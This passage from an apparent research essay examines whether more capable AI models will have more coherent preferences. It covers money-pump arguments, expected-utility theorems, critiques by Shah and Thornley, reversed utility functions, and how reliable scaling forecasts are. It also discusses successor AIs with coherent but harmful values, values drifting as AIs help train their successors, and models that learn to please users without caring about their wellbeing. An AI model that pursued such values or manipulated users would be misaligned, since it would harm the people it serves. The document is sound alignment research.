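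Training can also have broad, unintended effects. For example, training GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it contradict itself about its identity. A developer could therefore change a model's preferences while trying only to teach it a skill, and would not notice without repeating the same preference survey after each stage of training.

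## What theory says about capability, coherence and the content of values

The measurements so far cover only existing models. There is also an older, theoretical argument that any very capable agent must have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones would make it lose things it wants. This argument gives a reason to expect some pressure towards coherence, mainly in how an agent handles money, time and other resources. It doesn't prove that capable agents will be coherent, so we can't rely on it to predict coherent successors without a measured trend. It also gives no reason to expect their preferences to be good.

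### Money pumps

The car buyer with cyclic preferences prefers car A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she owns A, has 100 units of money, and will pay one unit to swap her car for one she prefers. A dealer trades her C for A and one unit, then B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit. She now owns A again and has 97 units, and each further round would cost her three more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses pizza toppings to make the same point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer pays a penny for one swap and makes the other two for free. She ends up with her original slice and one penny less, so she would have done better to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

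The car buyer's loss also depends on her considering each trade without looking ahead. If she knows that the dealer will make exactly these three offers, she can work backwards. Once she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A, so trading C for B would leave her with A and two fewer units. She prefers C to A, so she keeps C. She therefore makes only one trade, paying one unit for a car she prefers. This simple pump works only on people who don't plan ahead, but philosophers have designed more elaborate ones to exploit people who do.

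*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that a trader could exploit language models' intransitive preferences in this way.

Inconsistent prices can cause losses too. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

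The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He could save more people by moving money from one use to another unless he already spends it roughly as if he had put a single price on a life. He needn't have a price in mind, and Yudkowsky allows that he might count one 10-year-old as much as five 70-year-olds, provided he does so consistently. By this standard, a tenfold exchange rate between lives of different nationalities, like the one in GPT-4o's survey answers, isn't incoherent if the agent applies it everywhere.

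Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he argues that a machine much more intelligent than we are will look coherent to us, because we may be unable to see its remaining inconsistencies. That is plausible for inconsistencies that harm its performance, which it would have a reason to find and fix, but less plausible for those that don't, because it could leave them uncorrected and visible to us.

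### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known formal result about coherence is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It has four conditions on preferences between gambles. Two are completeness and transitivity. A third, continuity, requires that if someone prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good to her as $M$. The traveller's mixture for Bangkok was a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The fourth condition, independence, requires that her preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

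According to the theorem, someone's preferences between gambles meet all four conditions if and only if they rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

Many people violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $0.11\,U(\text{\$1m}) > 0.10\,U(\text{\$5m})$ and the second implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function can produce both choices.

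The theorem establishes what follows if an agent's preferences meet its conditions. It doesn't establish that any agent's preferences will meet them, and it has no premise about intelligence, money pumps or survival. A prediction about advanced AI therefore needs two further assumptions, that agents who violate the conditions will lose out and that capable agents won't let this happen. Most of the dispute is about these assumptions.

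### Whether any behaviour counts as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains his objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let $h$ be the entire history of the world up to some moment and $a$ a possible action. We can define

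$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the creature does in fact do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A creature that only twitches maximises its utility function perfectly if the function gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. The creature has no plan and is harmless, so we can't infer that a system is pursuing a dangerous goal merely from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

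This can also excuse anyone who appears to have fallen for a money pump. Perhaps the car buyer wanted to own each car for a few minutes and thought three units was a fair price. In Grace's example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted the trip.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Shah's construction works because it lets utility depend on every detail of history, including the agent's own actions. If the car buyer cares only about which car and how much money she ends up with, nothing she cares about justifies losing the three units.

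The forced-choice surveys avoid the problem because researchers fix the list of outcomes in advance. A model that answers at random will fail their tests, so passing is evidence of coherence. But Shah's objection does show that dangerous goals can't be derived from coherence alone. We also need a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes. Training may give us one, because developers often reward a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests, rather than for a particular sequence of actions.

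### Preferences with gaps

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online encyclopedia article, describes such theorems as broadly showing that an agent must be following dominated strategies if we can't explain its behaviour by a consistent ranking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees. In the discussion of his post *there are no coherence theorems*, he defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He argues that no such theorem exists, because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid those strategies.

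Suppose a museum director owns a framed painting. She would rather have it framed than unframed, but she can't rank either version against a certain manuscript. Someone offers her the manuscript for the framed painting, and she accepts because she has no preference between them. He then offers her the painting without its frame for the manuscript, and she accepts for the same reason. She is now worse off than if she had refused both trades.

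Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you previously turned down. The director has given up the framed painting, so she refuses the unframed one and keeps the manuscript. She doesn't have to act against her preferences, because she had none between the manuscript and the unframed painting.

A critic who has written a book on money pumps objected that the rule is hard to justify at the moment of the second trade. By then the framed painting is gone and nothing still on offer is better than the unframed one, so it is unclear why the director should care what she could have had earlier. Thornley replied that his question was what advanced AI will do, not whether rationality requires the rule, and that a system could follow the rule whether or not philosophers think it has a reason to.

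Another commenter challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Others pointed out that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to fill some of the gaps in its preferences, and that filling them arbitrarily could create cycles that would make it easier to exploit.

Thornley's rule works for preference gaps but not for cycles. If the car buyer can take any one of the three cars, she will always turn down one that she prefers to the one she picks. The museum director doesn't have this problem, because without cycles, any finite set of options contains at least one that is no worse than any other. Theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect capable agents to get rid of preference cycles than to expect them to develop a preference between every pair of options. Models may become more decisive as they improve, which Mazeika and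 colleagues treated as a sign of completeness, but a capable agent doesn't need that decisiveness to avoid being exploited.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The risk of exploitation also depends on an agent's surroundings. A commenter on Thornley's post asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligence. Financial markets might, but an agent could learn to trade carefully and stay inconsistent about everything else.

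Some cycles of preference are wasteful even without a swindler, though. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but thinks the more important question is which behaviour is likely. An agent's actions may fit some strange utility function even though they conflict with the preferences that produced them. If the agent can notice the conflict, it has a reason to change.

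Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the program's actual goals are for its user to have money and a good membership, and it just weighs them differently each time, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. But an outside observer could suppose that its goal was exactly this sequence of purchases.

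Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more coherence. The agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select a better version, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. In each case, she expects the result to resemble the original agent with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. She also thinks agents will usually become more goal-directed in the process, much as a company makes more progress in any direction once it stops alternating between three chief executives with different plans.

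This is a good argument for a tendency toward coherence, but nobody knows how strong the tendency is. Grace points out that people still make the inconsistent choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure toward coherence applies only to entities whose choices could thwart their preferences.

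The pressure should also be stronger where inconsistency does more harm. A model that manages a company's computing budget wastes money every time it values the same server at two different prices, and somebody will probably notice. In a survey, a model can prefer a kayak to a mug, a mug to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak without losing anything, because it never has to trade them. If Grace's argument is right, coherence will therefore appear first in decisions about resources and may come much later, if at all, for questions that an agent never has to act on. This limits how far the survey trend can confirm the theory, because the surveys asked about many outcomes that no model has ever actually had to choose between.

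### Values that depend on context

Some researchers doubt that learning produces a single set of values. According to shard theory, training gives an agent many separate inclinations, each strongest in situations like those where it was rewarded. A person may be ambitious at work, generous with friends and timid on the road, with no fixed formula for weighing these inclinations against one another. Such a person might refuse a pill that made her maximise a single utility function, because it would destroy much of what she cares about.

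A critic might answer that inclinations that reinforce each other will achieve more than those that conflict, so they should gradually come to dominate. Something like this happens to some extent when people give up an evening's pleasure to keep a promise. But defenders of shard theory can reply that the balance among inclinations still depends on the situation, so no fixed weighting has to emerge.

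Whether an agent loses resources by valuing things differently in different contexts depends on what it can trade between them. Suppose an agent will give 9 batteries for a generator when it is dealing with emergencies, but will accept 5 batteries for the generator when it is doing routine accounts. Each time it acquires the generator and trades it back, it loses 4 batteries. That loss may be reasonable if a generator is more useful in an emergency. But if the agent was preparing for the same possible power cut in both contexts, it has wasted the batteries and has a reason to value the generator the same in both.

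The evidence on language models partly fits the contextual view. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shifted a lot between writing tasks, while the broad order of outcomes hardly changed. Andrews also cites an experiment in which models made substantially less consistent spending choices when given specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert. He recommends testing coherence within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in different roles. That is sensible if the roles are like different employees. But if a successor made every important decision itself, conflicts between its roles would be conflicts in its own plans.

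### Reversing every preference

A perfectly coherent successor could still have terrible values. A reversed utility function is just as coherent as the original, and most of the measures used on language models give both the same score.

Reversing every one of a model's survey answers changes neither its decisiveness nor its rate of preference cycles. If the model chose a fall in poverty over an asteroid strike in 19 of 20 answers, the reversed model chooses the asteroid strike in 19 of 20, so its decisiveness on that pair is still 95%. A cycle with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A becomes a cycle with B preferred to A, C to B and A to C.

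The fit of a utility function doesn't change either. If we reverse the sign of every mean in the Thurstonian model and leave the variances alone, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu_x+\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

This equals the reversed model's probability of making that choice. The reversed utilities therefore predict the reversed answers as accurately as the original utilities predicted the original answers, including on held-out pairs. The errors on gambles also stay the same size, because reversal changes the sign of both numbers compared.

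Swapping only two outcomes in a model's ranking, such as an asteroid strike and a kayak, would also leave the cycle rate and the fit over the full list of outcomes unchanged. But the model would then prefer an asteroid strike to a kayak, so it would be dangerous to give it any control over asteroids.

Reversal does change the strict ladder score that Ajayi and colleagues used. A curve that rises from 2 wins out of 20 to 18 becomes one that falls from 18 to 2, and it fails because they decided in advance which versions of an outcome were better. The ladder test therefore measures agreement with a (usually uncontroversial) value judgement as well as coherence.

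A developer could train a model to be coherent without improving its values. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training whenever no utility function can explain its choices, which wouldn't require anyone to label the right answers. A model could avoid the penalty completely whatever its goals were, and Andrews stresses that its beliefs and utility function could both be terrible.

Very high scores don't always require great ability either. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, divided budgets between two goods. On an index where 1 means the choices are essentially consistent with maximising a utility function, it averaged above 0.997 and did better than people in comparable experiments. More complicated budgets might have exposed more inconsistencies, but the index measures only consistency, so even a perfect score wouldn't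 show whether the model bought the right things.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, an AI could be far better than people at science, planning and persuasion while pursuing a goal we would find worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

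Narrow systems give the thesis some support. If a programmer reverses the score that a chess engine maximises, the engine will search for ways to lose, looking just as many moves ahead as before. But critics can reply that a chess engine doesn't understand why anyone would want to win. A mind that could fully understand cruelty might also see a reason not to be cruel, and act on it.

Someone could accept the reversal argument and still reject the orthogonality thesis, because the argument shows only that certain measurements can't distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite. This would be true even if every highly intelligent mind turned out to be kind.

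The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that good and bad values are equally likely, or that they will stay equally likely as AI becomes more capable. A developer could in principle train a highly capable model to value asteroid strikes, but nobody has a reason to, and the training would have to counteract a great deal of human writing that treats asteroid strikes as bad. Shared human data may partly explain why the measured preferences of capable models have become more similar, and it makes a complete reversal very unlikely.

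Shared training data is less reassuring about the rest of a model's values. People write approvingly about kindness, but also about revenge, conquest and getting rich. A model can learn to value all of these and still rank an asteroid strike among the worst outcomes. Values could also get worse as models improve, depending on what developers reward. If a company rewards a model for keeping customers talking, a more capable version may become better at pleasing them without valuing their wellbeing.

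More capable systems might also improve their values by thinking about them. People sometimes realise that a practice they grew up with is unjust, and a system that knew more and reasoned better might do this more often. But a system could know what is right without caring about it, just as a con artist knows what his victims think of fraud and defrauds them anyway. To look for moral learning, researchers could give models sound and unsound moral arguments that most people find equally persuasive, then check whether the models' choices change in separate tasks. If more capable models increasingly changed their behaviour in response to the sound arguments only, that would be some evidence that capability improves values. If they only became better at identifying the sound arguments, that would be evidence about their knowledge but not their motives.

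### Coherence and a successor's worth

Coherence could still matter a great deal in a successor, even if it isn't evidence of good values. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trust requires coherence. They also connect coherence to character, since we rely on people partly because their commitments last, and note that influential theories of justice depend on people having this capacity.

That argument is convincing for only some parts of coherence. We need to know that a doctor who protects one patient's privacy will protect the next patient's too, but she doesn't have to be able to rank every possible combination of privacy, pain relief and cost. A successor could have gaps in its preferences and still be trustworthy, as long as it treated similar cases alike and reliably refused to do certain things.

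Coherence also makes an agent more effective at whatever it is trying to do. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each of which shifts some resource by one unit either towards people or away from them. If the direction of each shift is random, the net shift will typically be about 100 units in either direction. If all the shifts go in the same direction, it will be 10,000 units. This example is simplified, since a single irreversible mistake could do enormous damage on its own.

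Whether the extra effectiveness is worth having depends on the successor's values. Suppose it has a 60% chance of good values, worth 10, and a 40% chance of bad ones, worth −20. The expected value is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. If greater coherence made the successor ten times as effective in both cases, the expected value would fall to −20. Increasing effectiveness equally in both cases raises the expected value only if it was already positive.

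Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that human values have many parts, and that a successor with most of them could still ruin the future if it lacked just one. In his example, a powerful mind that valued happiness and discovery but never got bored might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever. This behavior would be coherent, and the more consistently the mind pursued its aim, the less variety it would leave in the world.

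He concludes that a valuable future must inherit human values in considerable detail. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more open to successors whose preferences differ from ours. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he asks which of them we should be happy to see flourish on their own terms, and calls an AI a good successor if it would be reasonable to hand the universe over to it. He separates this from whether the AI deserves moral concern, since we might have a duty not to mistreat a mind and still have good reasons not to put it in charge.

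Christiano thinks people are too quick to compare AI to children, who grow up to live their own lives in ways their parents can be happy about even without understanding them. He argues that comparing AI to corporations would be just as accurate. We can imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the universe with some strange form of profit as easily as we can imagine our AI descendants filling it with some strange form of art.

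We couldn't tell from a coherence score whether we had built a system like the corporation or one like the child. If anything, the corporation would probably score higher, because it has a simpler goal and more stable preferences than a child.

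## How far the trend can be extended

Theory gives some reason to expect capable agents to become more coherent, but it doesn't predict how quickly or how far, so forecasts have to rely mainly on measurements of existing models. Predicting a later model's values from today's models requires forecasting both how coherent it will be and what it will prefer. The measured trend is probably good enough to predict the direction of change in coherence over a few model generations. There is much less evidence for predicting what later models will prefer, because hardly anyone has measured the same preferences in successive models.

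### How much 33 models can show

Of the 33 chat models that Mazeika and colleagues list in their appendix, 23 are Llama models from Meta or Qwen models from Alibaba. If Alibaba had found a way to make Qwen2.5 answer more consistently, all seven sizes would show the improvement, but they would not be seven independent confirmations of a trend.

The 95% confidence interval around the 75.6% correlation between MMLU scores and fit is probably wider than the 50% to 89% that 23 independent models would give, because the models come from only nine families, even counting each generation of Llama and Qwen separately. If each family supplied only one independent observation, the interval would run from about 18% to 95%. That is too wide, because models in the same family differ in size and comparing them is informative.

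Testing more models of the same kind would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show what causes the trend. Size, release date, post-training and general knowledge tended to rise together in these models. Suppose each generation had ten times the parameters of the last and twice the post-training, and coherence rose by 5 points each time. Either change could explain the whole rise. If a developer then kept the size fixed and quadrupled the post-training, coherence would stay the same if size had caused the rise, but go up by 10 points if post-training had. This matters because developers now get more of their gains from post-training than they did when the sample was collected.

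MMLU is also an awkward measure to extrapolate along because scores can't exceed 100%. If a model already answers 88% of the questions correctly, a more capable one can score at most 12 points higher. We could extend a fitted line to a perfect score, but it would give the same forecast for any two models with perfect scores, even if only one of them could also run a company.

### A ceiling that the data don't reveal

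Even with a better measure of capability, similar curves can lead to very different forecasts. Here is an example with invented numbers. Models at capability levels 1, 2 and 3 have held-out accuracies of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.92. We fit a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off:

$$y = \frac{c}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}},$$

where $x$ is the capability level and $c$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. With a ceiling of 1, the fit gives $a \approx 0.41$ and $b \approx 0.67$. With a ceiling of 0.95, it gives $a \approx 0.19$ and $b \approx 1.05$.

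| Capability level | Measured accuracy | Curve with a ceiling of 1 | Curve with a ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.853 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.919 | 0.918 |
| 6 | not yet measured | 0.988 | 0.949 |

The curves differ by only about 0.01 over the measured levels. Sampling noise could easily hide that difference, since an accuracy of 0.85 estimated from 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.011. The real data also scatter much more than these three points do. The correlation between MMLU scores and fit is 75.6%, which leaves about 43% of the variation in fit unexplained.

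At level 6, the first curve leaves 1.2% of choices unpredicted and the second leaves 5.1%. Accuracy could level off below 1 even if a model's preferences were coherent, because no utility function can predict which option a model will choose when it is indifferent. So we can't assume that accuracy will approach 1 as models improve.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran into a real version of this problem with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text. Researchers usually describe it with a formula such as

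$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. As both grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss approaches $e$, the irreducible error. A forecast for a very large network is therefore mostly a forecast of $e$. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates, each from 128 training runs on networks with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimated curves agreed well near the data, but their values for $e$ varied wildly.

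The assumption made about irreducible error can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a manageable range. One arrangement did better over the range they tested. The other appeared to overtake it eventually when they fitted a separate irreducible error for each, but not when they assumed that both had the same one.

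### How scaling forecasts have fared

The decline in pretraining loss is still the best-established scaling trend. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, which, according to Lourie and colleagues, led developers to train early language models on too little data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methodological choices, such as how to count parameters, that matter most in small models.

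How carefully researchers tune a network's training settings matters even more. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable trend. With 256, they found one that correctly predicted the loss of a network with 268 million parameters from the losses of networks with up to 34 million. Similarly, if developers post-train their largest models more carefully, those models may look more coherent partly for that reason, which could distort a trend in coherence.

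People mostly want models to perform tasks, though, and task performance has been harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, as the models improved, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern.

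A second study also tested ten of these tasks, and three showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the trend was clean in one study and irregular in the other. The two studies differed in several details, including how many answers the models could choose from. A preference survey resembles these tasks more than it resembles pretraining loss, so its trend may not hold if the format changes.

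On some tasks, models perform worse as they get larger, which is known as inverse scaling. Sometimes the decline later reverses, and performance follows a U shape. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted further decline. Lourie and colleagues cite Caballero and colleagues (2023) on "broken" scaling laws, in which a curve that fits one range of sizes stops fitting beyond some point. Data from before such a break usually can't show whether or where it will occur.

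Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the task, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right in a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%. If the digits are independent and only a completely correct answer counts, its score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a jump in the score. Lourie and colleagues note that other jumps persist with different scoring.

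The same effect matters for coherence. The strict ladder test that Ajayi and colleagues used fails a model on a seven-step curve if any of the six upward moves lowers its win count. If each move independently had an 80% chance of avoiding a fall, 26% of curves would pass. At 95%, 74% would pass. Gradual improvement could therefore look like a sudden gain on this test and barely show up on a more lenient one, so a forecast has to specify which measure of coherence it uses.

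The most encouraging results come from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They combined the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families into a few general measures of capability and used these to predict performance on other tasks. They fitted curves to the 47 models trained with the least computation and mostly predicted the performance of the other 30 well, including on tasks where other researchers had reported sudden jumps.

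Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and by September had tested them on 20 newer models. The predictions again held up well. Predictions from training computation alone were much less accurate, probably because some model families get more capability from the same computation than others. This is a good reason to plot coherence against measured capability rather than size. But their formula allows errors to fall to zero, which is more reasonable for subtraction problems than for preference surveys.

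Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models from one family to predict a 12-billion-parameter model's performance on one benchmark. Forecasts based on training computation were useful only when they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the larger model's computation. If a similar limit applied to coherence, today's models would provide little evidence about systems trained with thousands of times as much computation.

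Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 earlier models. For the best models of the time, the methods' typical errors ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points. The most accurate method started from a model's release date, a proxy for better training methods, more computation and everything else that improves with time. This works only while those things keep improving together.

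Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 models would solve 54% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with simple supporting software and 87% with the best available. This software had already made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% with their simple version and 62.2% with the best public one. They warned that their forecast could be too low because it left out gains from letting models reason for longer. A forecast of preference coherence would be similarly incomplete if it ignored whether a model reasons before choosing.

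In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether trends last from one set of releases to the next. For each benchmark, they estimated a score that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation should exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On advanced mathematics, later models kept exceeding the boundary.

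The periods Zhang and colleagues predicted were only three months long, and their tests stayed within the range of computation already covered. Their results are evidence that some trends survive changes in training over a short time, but not that those trends extend to much larger models. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without any extra pretraining computation.

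Given these results, a careful forecast one or two model generations ahead can be worth making. But none of these studies tested a forecast across a gap in capability nearly as large as the one between a current chatbot and a system that could take over humanity's decisions, and no one has yet tested a forecast of coherence in this way.

### What newer models add

Researchers can now test the trend on some models released after the 2025 sample. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was in the sample, scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Researchers could fit a curve to the 2025 results, use it to predict Astra's coherence, and then give Astra the same survey. No one appears to have published such a test.

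The nearest thing is a set of partial repeats. The table compares the measures from the 2025 study with later work.

| Measure in the 2025 study | Later measurement | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of fitted utilities | Seven newer models, by Zhou and Ackerman | Narrower lists of outcomes |
| Preference cycles | Several 2026 studies, including *AI Revealed Preferences* | Choices between tasks, investments or moral violations |
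| Decisiveness | Strength of preference in *AI Revealed Preferences* | Choices between tasks |
| Consistency on gambles | No direct repeat found | |
| Valuing means according to their ends | No direct repeat found | |
| Opposition to having preferences reversed | No direct repeat found | |

Zhou and Ackerman's near-ceiling fits are compatible with either a continued rise or a plateau, because the seven models' averages differ too little to show a trend. Even a perfect repeat of the original survey would have this problem. GPT-4o already reached 92.0%, so a prediction of 92% to 100% could hardly fail. A better test would use pairs of outcomes that are hard for models to rank.

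Ajayi and colleagues gave their ladder test to only one model from the original sample, Llama 3.1 8B. It passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard did even with reasoning. If the 2025 trend applied to this measure, GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, should have done much better. One shared model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has ended or never applied to the ladder test. Ajayi and colleagues also caution that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

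The evidence from newer models is mixed, and most of the uncertainty comes from changes in the tests. Giving the original survey to a dozen old and new models would remove much of that uncertainty. At the original rate of questioning, each model would have to give about 180,000 single-letter answers.

### Whether successors belong to the same series

A trend fitted to chat models from 2024 applies to later systems only if developers train them in roughly the same way. Developers already use more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. As this training increases, preferences learned from human writing may matter less. For example, a model rewarded for finishing thousands of software projects might come to value finishing for its own sake, even if surveys of earlier models showed no sign of this.

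Long autonomous tasks could also change a system's preferences, because a system that works for weeks has to rely on notes about its earlier decisions, and those notes influence its later ones. It might settle into a consistent way of choosing, or its preferences might drift. The 2025 survey presented each question separately, so it couldn't detect either.

AI systems may also do more of the research that produces the next generation. If they choose the training data and grade the results, they could pass on their own preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. This would make a successor more like its predecessors, at least at first. But small grading errors could build up over several generations, especially if each generation takes months instead of years and people have less time to check the changes.

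Developers can train for consistency directly. Ajayi and colleagues hope to use their ladders as a reward in training, and they cite work that trains models to be consistent so that they flatter users less and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. If this becomes common, coherence will depend more on developers' decisions than on a trend. Scores on the tests used in training might also rise faster than coherence in general.

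A more capable system might also change its values by thinking about them. For example, it might believe that all people matter equally but rank lives in some countries above others. If it noticed the conflict, it could start valuing the lives equally, or it could decide that people don't matter equally. Either change would make it more coherent, but the two would lead it to treat people very differently. To predict which change it would make, we would need to know how it weighs a general principle against a particular judgement, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't show that.

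There are also good reasons to expect continuity between current models and later ones, which will probably still learn from much of the same human writing and from text about their predecessors. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the character their customers like and to make its decisions consistent.

Some forecasting evidence also supports continuity. Ruan and colleagues found that three general measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores across 21 model families, despite quite different training data. If coherence depends mainly on the same general capabilities, it may keep rising even as training changes. This is more plausible for avoiding careless contradictions than for ranking one country's people above another's, which doesn't look like a skill.

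Similarity between neighbouring generations isn't enough to predict what far more capable models will prefer. Suppose each model's utilities correlate at 0.9 with its predecessor's. If the changes in each generation are independent of earlier changes, the correlation with the original falls to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ after five generations and $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten. But if every generation varies around a fixed centre, perhaps set by human writing, the correlation between any two can stay at 0.9 however far apart they are.

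Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities by comparing only neighbouring models. The expected correlations between models two generations apart are 0.81 and 0.90, so comparing three generations could begin to separate the possibilities if the measurements were precise enough. Developers would also find a gradual drift hard to notice, since each new model would seem much like the one before. Retraining could also change the preferences abruptly, and then neither pattern would hold.

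### A protocol for a defensible forecast

Researchers could do much better than extending a line through the 2025 results. A good forecast would require five things.

1. A fixed test. Every model should take the same survey twice, in the same settings. The survey should include many close pairs, so that even strong models score well below the maximum, and researchers should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

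2. Matched families. Each family should contain several sizes trained on the same data in the same way. Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely separated sizes to be more informative than many similar ones. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough for many of their predictions, so this needn't be a huge project.

3. Controlled post-training. Researchers should take the same pretrained networks, give each size two or more kinds of post-training, and repeat the survey after every stage. If the small and large models become equally coherent under one method but not another, the method matters more than size. At least one version should include reinforcement learning on long tasks, since successors are likely to have a lot of it.

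4. Preregistered predictions. Before a new model comes out, researchers should publish the curves they have fitted and the result that would count against them. They should plot coherence against a measure of capability that the strongest models haven't exhausted, and try curves with different ceilings. They should separately predict how closely the new model's ranking of outcomes will match its predecessor's, because a successful forecast of coherence wouldn't confirm a forecast of values.

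5. Stated intervals. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole families instead of treating siblings as independent, and they should include the disagreement between plausible curves. For example, they might give an 80% chance that the next model's accuracy on close pairs will be between 84% and 91%. Over many such forecasts, about eight in ten results should fall inside the stated range. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow or the new models no longer follow the old trend. The intervals should widen with distance, and for systems far beyond any tested model they may be too wide to rule out either a plateau or near-perfect coherence.
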